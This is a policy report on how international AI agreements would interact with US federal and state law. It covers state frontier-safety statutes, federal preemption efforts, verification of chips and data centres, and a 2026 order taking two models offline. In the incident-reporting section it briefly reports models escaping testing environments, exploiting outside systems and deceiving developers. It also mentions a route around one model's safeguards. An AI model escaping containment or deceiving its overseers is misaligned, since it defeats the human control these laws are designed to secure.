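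In *Zschernig v. Miller* (1968), the Supreme Court struck down an Oregon law for intruding into foreign affairs, without requiring a conflicting federal policy. The law let people living abroad inherit property in the state only if they could show, among other things, that their own government would not confiscate it. State judges had used such laws to pass judgment on communist countries. The Court ruled against Oregon even though the Justice Department had said that the law did not unduly interfere with diplomacy. The Supreme Court has not struck down another state law on this theory since, but in 2012 the federal appeals court that covers California used it to strike down a state law that gave heirs of Armenian genocide victims more time to sue insurers.

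Suppose the president and China's leader signed a non-binding understanding to let each other's experts visit large data centres. Two states have laws that the White House dislikes. One bans such visits, and the other requires developers to publish plans for handling severe risks.

The law on safety plans would very probably survive a court challenge. It treats American and foreign developers alike, serves the ordinary state purpose of protecting the public, and does not stop anyone from visiting a data centre. *Crosby* does not apply without a federal statute. *Garamendi* concerned a binding agreement to settle claims, and the Court in *Medellín* confined that line of cases to such settlements. Striking down the law under *Zschernig* would require reading that case too broadly, since nearly any rule for a global industry has some effect abroad. A federal trial court rejected similar arguments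 against California's climate agreement with Québec.

The visitor ban would be easier to challenge, because it singles out foreigners and blocks exactly what the president had promised. A court might strike it down under *Zschernig* or a broad reading of *Garamendi*. But the state would reply that the president cannot turn a promise with no legal force into a rule that binds its residents, and after *Medellín* it would have the stronger argument. The president could not solve the problem with an executive order either. Executive orders direct federal officials, so the December 2025 order against state AI laws could direct them to bring lawsuits but could not itself repeal a state statute.

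### Four ways to make the sample agreement

American law uses the word "treaty" more narrowly than international law does, for agreements made under Article II of the Constitution. These need the approval of two thirds of the senators present, so if all 100 attend, 34 can block one. An executive agreement is just as binding internationally but does not need that vote. Congress may authorise one by statute, or the president may rely on the office's own constitutional powers. According to the ALI Adviser, a site run by a body of American judges, lawyers and scholars, the United States made 702 Article II treaties and 11,698 executive agreements between 1939 and 1989. Washington's choice of an executive agreement need not worry a partner as long as Congress stands behind it.

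The table applies each legal form to the sample agreement. A "conflicting" state law is one like the visitor ban.

| Legal form | Does a conflicting state law fall? | Who can enforce the agreement? | How easily can a later president leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article II treaty with an implementing statute | Yes. The statute overrides it, with support from both the commerce and treaty powers. | Federal agencies and courts can enforce the statute against developers. Other parties can allege a breach of international law. | Probably alone, after any notice the treaty requires. The statute stays until Congress repeals it. |
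| Agreement authorised by Congress | Yes, if Congress has written the duties into law. Permission to negotiate may not be enough. | The same bodies, as far as the statute reaches. | Probably alone, unless Congress has forbidden it. The statute stays. |
| President's own agreement | Probably not, because the president cannot usually make domestic law alone. | Other parties can allege a breach. American courts probably could not make developers comply. | Easily, after any notice the agreement requires. |
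| Political commitment | Almost certainly not, because it has no legal force. | No court. Other governments can protest or retaliate. | At once, with no legal penalty. |

An Article II treaty would be the firmest basis for the sample agreement, but the Senate's vote would not be enough. Warshawsky thinks a treaty probably cannot create crimes or spend federal money by itself, which would leave the agreement with no funds for inspectors and no criminal penalty for a developer who ignored a halt order. The House of Representatives would also have to agree to a statute. The chemical weapons treaty shows how long this can take. The United States signed it in January 1993, and the Senate approved it in April 1997 with pages of conditions. According to the Congressional Research Service, the ratification debate was mainly about how to protect American businesses during international inspections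 and whether the treaty would lead to disarmament. Congress did not pass the statute until October 1998, so for about a year and a half after the Senate's vote, the country was bound by a treaty that it lacked the domestic law to carry out fully.

Mulligan explains that the Senate can also attach reservations when it approves a treaty, and that the president cannot ratify the treaty without accepting them. If the treaty allowed reservations, a senator worried about state powers could use one to add a federal clause.

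An agreement authorised by Congress could bind the states as a treaty can, but would need only ordinary majorities in both houses. Congress could approve the text and pass the domestic rules in one statute, avoiding a gap like the one that followed the chemical weapons vote. However, the agreement's force over state law would depend on the statute authorising it. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) found that the State Department often cites statutes that do not expressly authorise the agreement. A court would hesitate to strike down a state law on the basis of such an agreement.

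An agreement the president makes alone works best for things the president already controls. For example, a president could promise notice of training runs on federal supercomputers and order the officials in charge to send it. Such an agreement is harder to apply to private developers, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the courts have said little about how far the president's power to make these agreements extends beyond settling claims. An agreement that limited military AI might also conflict with an arms control law that forbids the president to limit American armaments significantly without a treaty or an act of Congress.

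An older statute can sometimes fill the gap. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order under the Defense Production Act of 1950 that required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, which is close to part (a) of the sample agreement. Because Congress had not written the requirement into law, President Trump could end it without Congress, and he revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

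A political commitment requires the least of Washington. The State Department has justified every one it has reported since October 2023, including a multilateral understanding on the responsible military use of AI, by citing the president's authority to represent the country abroad. Since 2023 the department has had to send Congress the texts of significant non-binding commitments and publish most of them, which helps outsiders see what a president has promised. But the law exempts commitments made under the Defense Department's authority, and it does not clearly require officials to write down oral ones. Both gaps could apply to the Shenzhen understanding on military decisions.

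All four forms have to respect individual rights. The Court held in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that the government cannot use an international agreement to avoid the Bill of Rights. A developer could insist that inspectors get a warrant, and one that had to abandon a training run might sue for compensation. A well-drafted statute would provide for both warrants and compensation.

### Leaving an agreement

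The Constitution sets out how to make a treaty but not how to end one. In the nineteenth century, Congress or the Senate usually took part in the decision to end a treaty. Presidents began ending treaties alone in 1899, and this became the norm over the following century, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026). When President Jimmy Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan, Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued him. In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed without deciding who was right.

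Congress has since tried to regain some control. In 2019 it required the president to give it 120 days' warning before leaving the Treaty on Open Skies, which let countries fly observation planes over each other's territory. The Trump administration gave notice to the other parties in 2020 without waiting. Justice Department lawyers argued that withdrawal was the president's exclusive decision, so Congress could not regulate it. In 2023 Congress went further and barred presidents from leaving NATO without the Senate's consent or an act of Congress. No court has yet ruled on that prohibition.

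Congress could write the same prohibition into an AI agreement, and it would have some legal force. If a president defied it and a court agreed to hear the case, the president could win only by showing that the power to withdraw belonged to the president alone. The Congressional Research Service thinks finding someone entitled to sue might be the greater obstacle to enforcing the prohibition. A plaintiff needs an injury of their own, and the whole public would share the loss of protection from dangerous AI. Developers would have little reason to sue, because withdrawal would release them from their duties.

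A notice period gives partners some protection. NATO members must give a year's notice before leaving. The same rule in the sample agreement would keep inspections going for another year and give other countries time to adjust their plans, though a developer could also use that year to prepare a training run for the day after it ends.

The implementing statute may be worth more than the treaty itself. Ending a treaty does not repeal an act of Congress, so a developer would still have to notify a federal agency of its training runs and report accidents to it, unless Congress had tied those duties to membership in the treaty. The president could enforce these duties half-heartedly, and foreign inspectors would lose their access, but the next president could rejoin without rebuilding the domestic system.

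### Which gaps come from federalism?

The gaps that federalism creates are the ones that would disappear if the United States had the same Congress, president and courts but no states. Congress would not have to pay for cooperation it could not command, nobody would ask whether a treaty could expand Congress's powers at the states' expense, and there would be no visitor ban to strike down. For the sample agreement, Congress could cover nearly all of these gaps with a clear statute, federal inspectors and enough money.

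The other gaps would remain. A third of the senators could block a treaty, and Congress could fail to pass the law needed to carry it out. A president could sign an agreement that no developer had to obey, and a successor could abandon it. These gaps come from the separation of Congress and president. A better statute alone cannot close them, because some arise when Congress passes no statute and others when a president claims the right to ignore one.

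An agreement the president makes without Congress combines the two problems. If a state's visitor ban kept inspectors out, the state would have been able to pass it because the country is a federation, and it would remain in force because Congress had not acted.

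## What do US states and Washington now demand of AI developers, and where do they conflict?

California requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. New York will do so from January 2027, and Illinois is phasing in similar rules with yearly outside audits. The federal government has no comparable law, and for the past year it has pressed states not to regulate AI. That pressure worked on some states that were still considering bills, but it did not stop New York or Illinois. None of the state laws contradicts an international AI commitment that the United States has made, though several would conflict with commitments it might make later.

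### Three laws on frontier developers

In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI bill tougher than the one he later signed. A group of experts then wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which offered a framework for regulating the most capable models. This led the California Legislature to pass *SB 53* (2025), which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025.

SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations, the threshold also used in President Biden's reporting order. Computation used in later rounds of training counts towards the total. These developers must publish basic facts about a new model no later than its release, and must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

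Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliated companies, must also publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is the risk of a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escaping its developer's control.

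The duty to follow the framework gives some legal force to the voluntary promises companies made at the Seoul summit. California's attorney general can now seek up to $1 million from a large developer that breaks its own framework. But the developer writes the framework and may weaken it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

New York followed with the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate, 2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026) copies most of California's definitions but adds a form of registration. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement naming its main owners and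 contact people, and it must pay a share of the regulator's costs.

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the third law on 6 July 2026. Dougherty's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) quotes him complaining that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation". The Illinois law goes furthest of the three because large developers will have to hire an independent auditor every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other and that the developer must publish a summary of the findings. The firm expects few auditors to qualify at first, since financial auditors lack expertise in AI safety and safety researchers often lack audit experience.

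| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Computation threshold | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Revenue above which further duties apply | $500 million a year | Same | Same |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
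| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Registration | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Largest civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

These laws would bring in fewer reports than the table suggests. All three define a critical safety incident in nearly the same way, as theft or loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that greatly raises the danger. California officials point to dozens of recent cases in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems. Developers would probably not have to report such an escape if nobody was hurt and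 the model did not deceive them.

In California and New York, the penalty for failing to report an incident applies only to large developers, so a smaller company that trained a frontier model would have a duty to report but would face no fine under these provisions if it didn't. A fixed computation threshold also becomes outdated as better training methods let developers build a leading model with fewer operations. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and consider whether outsiders could verify which companies the definitions cover, which a foreign government would also want to know.

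*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts and argues that a consensus is emerging on making developers publish safety frameworks, despite federal opposition to state rules. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative American Enterprise Institute, also favors starting with mandatory transparency, because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

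### California's plans to go further

California has also begun to regulate the people who check AI systems. By September 2026 Newsom had signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations to assess AI systems for safety and risk, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and standards for their independence. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), an early analysis of the second bill, describes minimum standards for audits that other state laws call for. The two laws help determine who can check a developer, but they do not appear to require frontier developers to be checked.

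On 18 September, two years after his veto, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop further safety rules (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). He also told them to speed up work under both laws and to study how the state and companies could shut down a dangerous model. One idea was to place independent checkers inside frontier companies (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*). Four outside experts advised the state, including Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office.

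The state published its recommendations on 18 November. As summarised in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they would have California:

- set baseline safety standards for all AI companies, which now largely write their own;
- require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment;
- expand incident reporting, make companies prepare verified ways to contain their models, and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency;
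- gain the power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

The legislature would have to turn these proposals into law. Newsom leaves office in January 2027. His elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Newsom has also invited Congress and President Trump to adopt the framework or use it as a minimum standard for national rules.

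The proposals would change the kind of regulation as well as its strictness. SB 53 lets developers choose their own safety measures and then holds them to those measures, whereas under the proposals the state would set the standards. AEI's point that detailed rules fall behind the technology applies more strongly to such standards. But disclosure rules cannot stop a model that is already causing harm.

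An emergency shutdown power would also be open to legal challenge if a single state held it. California could order a company based in San Francisco to shut down a model that was running in Texas and serving customers in Germany. The developer could argue that California was regulating conduct outside its borders, and the emergency might end before a court ruled.

### Washington's campaign against state AI laws

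President Trump signed the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* on 11 December 2025. It directs federal agencies to challenge state laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order relies on lawsuits, threats to federal funding and political pressure, and it calls for a Justice Department task force to bring the lawsuits.

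The department has backed two challenges by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. One concerned a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", meaning AI output that could lead to unfair decisions about people. xAI sued before the law took effect and cited the December order in its complaint, and the department joined the case in spring 2026 (Ko and Stroud, 2026, *How the Executive Branch Is Reshaping AI Federalism*). Colorado had repealed the law by mid-July (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). The lawsuit may have hastened the repeal, but the legislature had already postponed the law in 2025, before Trump signed his order. A federal proposal that July singled out the law even after its repeal, so the administration evidently still saw it as a useful target.

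The other challenge has gone badly for xAI so far. Minnesota banned AI tools that turn ordinary pictures of people into realistic nude images, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI argued that the ban violated free speech, and the Justice Department filed in its support, according to Constantin's (2026) *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*. On 4 September 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law. The judge found that the balance of interests weighed heavily in the state's favour, according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. But the judge relied mainly on xAI's three-month delay in suing and its failure to show irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The decision therefore does not settle whether states may pass such laws. xAI appealed the same day.

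Neither case concerned catastrophic risk, and the California, New York and Illinois laws were all still on the books when AEI compared them in late October.

The funding threats are harder to assess because they work by discouraging bills that might never have passed anyway. The December order tied some federal money, including broadband funding, to how states regulate AI. Ko and Stroud report that in Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed safety and transparency duties for AI developers. His bill won unanimous support in committee, then failed after federal officials and industry opposed it. Ko and Stroud also say that funding threats have affected how legislators in Missouri and Louisiana weigh AI bills. In Arizona, a proposal to label misleading AI-generated media lost momentum after the order.

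The Arizona example is weak evidence, since Ko and Stroud were involved in the early discussions and say only that the order may partly explain the change. They concede that states still pass many AI laws, but argue that the count doesn't show which bills legislators narrowed or dropped. New York and Illinois are counterexamples, since New York finished amending its law three months after the order and Illinois then passed the strictest of the three. The pressure seems to have worked best in states with Republican legislatures, which have more reason to avoid a fight with a Republican president. SB 53 remains law in California, where most leading American developers are based.

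On 20 March 2026 the White House released a legislative framework that left out the explicit funding threats and accepted that states could continue to protect consumers and children and to police fraud. It did not withdraw the December order, so Ko and Stroud regard the change as mostly one of wording. Meanwhile, a March order by the Governor of California (2026) lets the state's chief information security officer review changes to federal purchasing rules, decide whether they improperly restrict what California can buy, and recommend a response.

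In June 2026 Trump signed an order creating a voluntary federal review of new frontier models, according to Latham & Watkins. Developers can still find it hard to refuse when the reviewer is also a major customer. Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* reports that an ethics watchdog has sued for records of what it calls a "secret de facto regulatory regime". Members of Congress have proposed bills to displace state AI laws, but Congress has passed no general law on frontier safety to replace them.

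### Minimum and maximum commitments

Washington and the states disagree about domestic policy. A state law could also put the country in breach of an international agreement, depending on the kind of promise the country has made.

A minimum commitment obliges a country to do at least a certain amount, such as report incidents within the sample agreement's 72-hour deadline. A state that demanded reports within 24 hours would not break that commitment, and might make it easier for the country to keep. A maximum commitment limits how far a country may go, or requires it to treat people in a particular way. For example, if a country promised foreign developers that they would face no safety tests beyond an agreed list, a single state could break that promise by adding one more test.

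A lenient state law does not by itself breach a minimum commitment, but Washington could not rely on it to meet one. SB 53's 15-day deadline allows developers to report sooner but does not require it. Suppose the sample agreement were in force and a developer discovered an incident at noon on 1 March. The country's report would be due at noon on 4 March, but SB 53 would give the developer until 16 March, so the developer could obey California law and still leave Washington 12 days late. New York's 72-hour deadline would help only a little, since the developer could file with the state at the moment the country's report was due. New York's officials may pass such reports to other governments but do not have to. A federal law requiring developers to report directly to Washington would close the gap.

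A state that shields developers is more dangerous. If a state law gave companies the right to keep incident reports from every government except the state's own, it would block information the United States had promised to provide, and could put the country in breach until Congress overrode the law.

Washington could also cause a breach by winning a lawsuit against a state law. If it promised other countries incident reports, relied on SB 53 to produce them, and then persuaded a court to strike the law down, it would lose its means of keeping the promise.

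Maximum commitments could clash with existing state laws in several ways. A promise of uniform treatment would conflict with them if it means the same rules throughout the country, since only Illinois requires an audit and California allows five times as long to report an incident. If it means treating foreign developers like American ones, the three laws already comply, because their definitions do not mention nationality.

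Mutual recognition is harder. If the United States and Britain agreed to accept each other's safety tests, a developer that had passed the British tests would still need an audit of its compliance with Illinois law. The state laws contain a partial solution. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its emergency management agency finds the requirements equivalent, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires that the federal rules include independent audits. Washington could therefore write the British tests into federal guidance and ask Illinois to recognise it, but Illinois would still decide whether the guidance was good enough. California and New York have similar clauses, but only for incident reporting, and New York would still require a copy of each report.

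State disclosure laws could also conflict with an international agreement if Washington had promised not to share information seen by inspectors with anyone outside the agreement. The state laws require developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, though developers may redact them to protect national security or to comply with federal law. An Illinois auditor is entitled to more, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can require the auditor to read sensitive material on its premises, which reduces the risk of a leak but still lets an outsider see the information.

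Washington could also use contracts to avoid a conflict with California's SB 53, which does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. Without a statute, a president could try to write a secrecy promise into federal contracts with the main developers, which would exempt those companies from the conflicting part of SB 53. New York's law has no such exception.

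If California adopts the November proposals, state law could conflict with federal promises in a new way. Washington might promise an ally uninterrupted access to an American model for its hospitals or cyber defences, and a California shutdown order would cut off that access. A state cap on recursive self-improvement would cause less conflict, because no country has promised another that it will let its developers pursue this.

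### Does any state law contradict a promise already made?

No AI commitment that the United States has joined conflicts with a state law now in force. The Bletchley Declaration asks countries to cooperate, which no state prevents. The dialogue and incident channel with China run between national governments. SB 53 does not list foreign governments among the bodies that may receive California's incident reports, but it allows the state to send the reports to the federal government, which could pass them on. The Shenzhen understanding covers military decisions, and the three frontier laws exclude lawful federal activity from their definition of catastrophic risk.

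The Council of Europe's AI convention comes closest to a conflict. It requires parties to adopt or maintain measures to ensure that AI use respects equality and the ban on discrimination. Colorado's law was such a measure, and the state repealed it after the Justice Department joined the case against it. The repeal was not a breach, because the United States has not ratified the convention. Even as a party, it could have met the obligation through federal civil rights law or other measures. Here, too, the federal government and a state moved in the same direction.

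New York's law covers the guardrails on openness and incident reporting in Britain's proposed Manchester Compact, and Illinois's law also covers those on independent checks. The two states would therefore already be carrying out much of such a compact, but the federal government, which would have to sign it, opposes G20 rules on AI.

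## Which parts of a verifiable AI agreement would depend on the states?

Washington could verify compliance with most of an AI agreement without help from the states. Federal law can cover the chips, the companies that use them and the data centres that house them. States and localities matter most in finding undeclared data centres, because they issue permits and regulate much of the electricity supply. If Congress had authorised inspections, a hostile state could delay them but probably could not stop them.

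### Finding chips and watching what they do

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that a country is using its declared chips as it says, and that it has no large stock of undeclared ones.

Inspectors could guard against undeclared chips by following each new chip from the factory to a declared data centre. This is practical because few companies can make the chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest circuits (Koopmanschap and Barten 2026, *How to Catch a GPU*). Chips sold before tracking begins would be harder to find. The research group Epoch AI traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, but identified the buildings for only 15% of the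 total. Koopmanschap and Barten think roughly a million chips would remain unaccounted for after further tracing.

The federal government controls chip tracking in the United States, since it licenses exports and can demand records from American designers such as Nvidia. States have one useful source of additional records, because many exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax and usually require companies claiming the exemption to document their spending.

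A chip in a known location can still run an undeclared job. On-chip monitoring would give inspectors the closest view, with each chip keeping a signed log of its work for them to compare with the developer's declaration. However, researchers with small budgets have broken the security features of several leading chip companies, and Baker and colleagues warn that fixing such flaws could mean replacing millions of chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 hardware methods and found that the ones treaties most need are the least mature. One of these is a meter inside the chip that counts operations. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop it and four more years for it to become widespread enough. On that timeline, if development began in January 2027, the meters would be widespread enough between mid-2032 and the start of 2035.

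Inspectors could instead attach devices to existing chips, using network taps to sample the data passing between them and sensors to measure the power they draw. A mismatch with the declared work would be a reason to investigate. Because these devices observe chips from outside, they could miss a small share of undeclared work, and a tap is of little use if the developer encrypts the traffic and keeps the key. The designs still need years of testing. Congress could require chip makers and data-centre owners to accept either kind of monitoring, and a state might be involved only in issuing an electrical permit for the installation.

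According to Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), physical inspections could start almost at once if inspectors had access. Inspectors would count the chips and install cameras to show that none left the building. A count does not reveal what the chips are computing, so inspectors would also want to rerun parts of declared jobs on computers that both sides trust. Countries would first have to build those computers. If the owner refused entry, federal officials could seek a warrant from a federal judge.

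### Looking from outside and asking insiders

Satellites can observe data centres without anyone's permission. Koopmanschap and Barten describe an image classifier that recognised every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts, the power used by about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but missed all four below that size. Cooling explains most of the difference. A 10,000-chip site needs large cooling towers, which look odd beside such a small building, while a 1,000-chip site can use the same chillers as a hospital. A 100-chip site fits in a 12-metre container. This was a single analysis, and it did not include attempts to hide data centres.

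Whether that limit is good enough depends on how long a small site would take to train a large model. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second at a precision commonly used for training. If a site with 10,000 of them averaged 40% of that speed, it would reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in the state laws, in about 290 days. A 1,000-chip site would need about eight years, though ten such sites working together efficiently could match the larger one. Satellites are therefore adequate for detecting a developer that trains quickly at one large site, but poor at detecting one that trains more slowly across several small sites.

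Electricity records could help identify the smaller sites. Data centres draw a lot of power day and night, whereas most shops and offices use less after closing. But cryptocurrency mines and some factories also run continuously, and Ansari found no published estimate of how often power monitoring would mistake other activity for AI training. *How to Catch a GPU* lists utility cooperation as a requirement for this method, and in the United States, utilities are regulated largely by the states.

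Employees may know things that meters can't measure. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, not including staff at Microsoft, and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. With so many people involved, a large violation is hard to keep secret. Whistleblower programmes and interviews also need no new technology. They work less well if a violator uses a small, loyal team, which could get smaller as AI takes over more of the engineering.

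State law would help determine whether employees could safely talk to international inspectors, because states govern most employment contracts and many disputes over trade secrets. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people who confidentially report a suspected crime to a federal, state or local official, but not to an international inspector. A company could therefore sue an engineer in state court for telling an inspector something the engineer could safely have told the FBI. Congress could close this gap in the statute implementing the agreement. California's SB 53 already protects certain safety staff who warn the state attorney general or federal authorities about a catastrophic danger.

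### Permits and power lines

A developer building a large data centre usually needs zoning approval and building permits from a city or county. It also needs air-pollution permits, normally from a state or local agency, for any gas turbines and large sets of backup generators. State commissions regulate retail sales by private electricity companies, while the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission regulates wholesale sales and interstate transmission. Most of the Texas grid falls outside the federal commission's usual authority.

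These records can show more than a company has announced. In 2025 xAI applied to a county health department in Tennessee for a permit to run 15 gas turbines at its Memphis data centre. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposed the project, published aerial images showing 35 turbines at the site, and thermal images suggested that 33 were running. A foreign government could compare permits with images in the same way. Epoch AI already combines permits, company documents and satellite images to identify large sites.

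Permits describe a data centre before it opens, and electricity bills later show how heavily it is used. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that countries could share electricity data more readily than other intelligence because it is less sensitive. But a data centre with its own gas plant may buy little electricity from a utility, in which case its air permit could be the best official record of its size.

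Washington does not have to ask states for all of this. It cannot commandeer state agencies, but it can order private utilities and data-centre owners to report directly. The Energy Information Administration, the federal energy statistics agency, has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, as Koopmanschap and Barten note. But federal procedure can be an obstacle even when no state has to act. When the agency ordered miners to report their electricity use in early 2024, a Texas industry group and a mining company sued, arguing that it had skipped steps required by federal law. The agency dropped the survey and agreed to destroy the answers it had received.

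States have more influence over whether developers can build at all. In a video published with *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026), the commentator Conn Carroll discussed New York Governor Kathy Hochul's one-year ban on AI construction. A ban on new sites would not break the sample agreement, which promises access to data centres but not their construction. It might, however, push developers towards states with weaker records.

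A state can also affect sites that are already running. A 2025 Texas law lets the grid operator make very large new electricity users cut their consumption when power is short. This could slow a training run, though the law's purpose is to prevent blackouts. If a state cut off power to one data centre to obstruct an international inspection, the federal government would have a strong case for a court order restoring it.

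### The order that took two models offline

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic, a frontier developer based in San Francisco, a letter requiring a licence before the company let any foreign national use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic disputed the government's reasons but said it would comply by disabling both models for everyone. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

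ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called the controls the government's biggest step so far to restrict access to advanced models. According to a Reuters report in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. He also threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic said officials had shown it only a narrow way around Fable's safeguards, and that the method exposed minor software flaws other public models could also find.

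On 26 June a second letter allowed Mythos 5 back for listed organisations, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists what Anthropic had agreed to do in return:

- detect and deal with security risks;
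- work with the government on procedures for these and future models;
- report malicious activity to the government.

Commerce kept the right to restore the controls. No state had a part in the order or in the deal that ended it.

The letter's legal basis was much less certain than its effect. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter relied partly on a 2018 statute allowing temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The same statute defines what counts as an export, and in 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department had advised companies that remote use of software was not an export if they did not transfer the underlying technology or source code. Someone who queries Fable receives an answer, not a copy of the model. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, still found the legal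 framework plausible on its face, because some answers might themselves contain controlled information, such as instructions for a cyberattack. But the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

Emergency economic powers would not have been an easier route. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the main basis for American sanctions, does not let the president restrict "informational materials", and a model's answers might qualify. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued over the order on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which gave the court less reason to settle the question.

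The order is good evidence that the federal government can quickly take a released model out of use, at least when the developer chooses to obey, but weaker evidence that it can stop a training run. Export controls can limit who uses a model and which employees work on it, but a developer staffed by Americans could have gone on training. Rozenshtein concludes that Congress should provide standards and a proper procedure. A bill introduced on 23 July by Representatives Ted Lieu (D-California) and Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas) would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, with fines of up to $20 million a day for refusing.

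The June order would also have been hard for a foreign partner to assess. Anyone could see that the models had disappeared, but only the government and the company had the evidence behind the decision. S&P Global reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, later told members of Congress that the letter rested on the government's own assessment of the risks. Under the sample agreement, other parties would have to see such an assessment before they could jointly find a training run dangerous.

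### Inspectors in chemical plants and nuclear sites

The United States already admits international inspectors to private property. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires countries to declare plants that handle certain chemicals and to accept visits from an inspectorate in The Hague. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that these inspectors may also interview staff, and proposes similar interviews for AI. Inspections of private American plants began only in 2000, because federal agencies had to write the rules after Congress passed the implementing act in 1998.

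The act requires a warrant if an owner refuses entry. For a routine visit, federal officials need an administrative warrant, which they can get by showing that they chose the plant under the treaty's ordinary procedures. A challenge inspection, in which one country accuses another of cheating, requires a criminal warrant based on probable cause. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, approve warrants. In the United States, this could add a safeguard but could not replace the American warrant.

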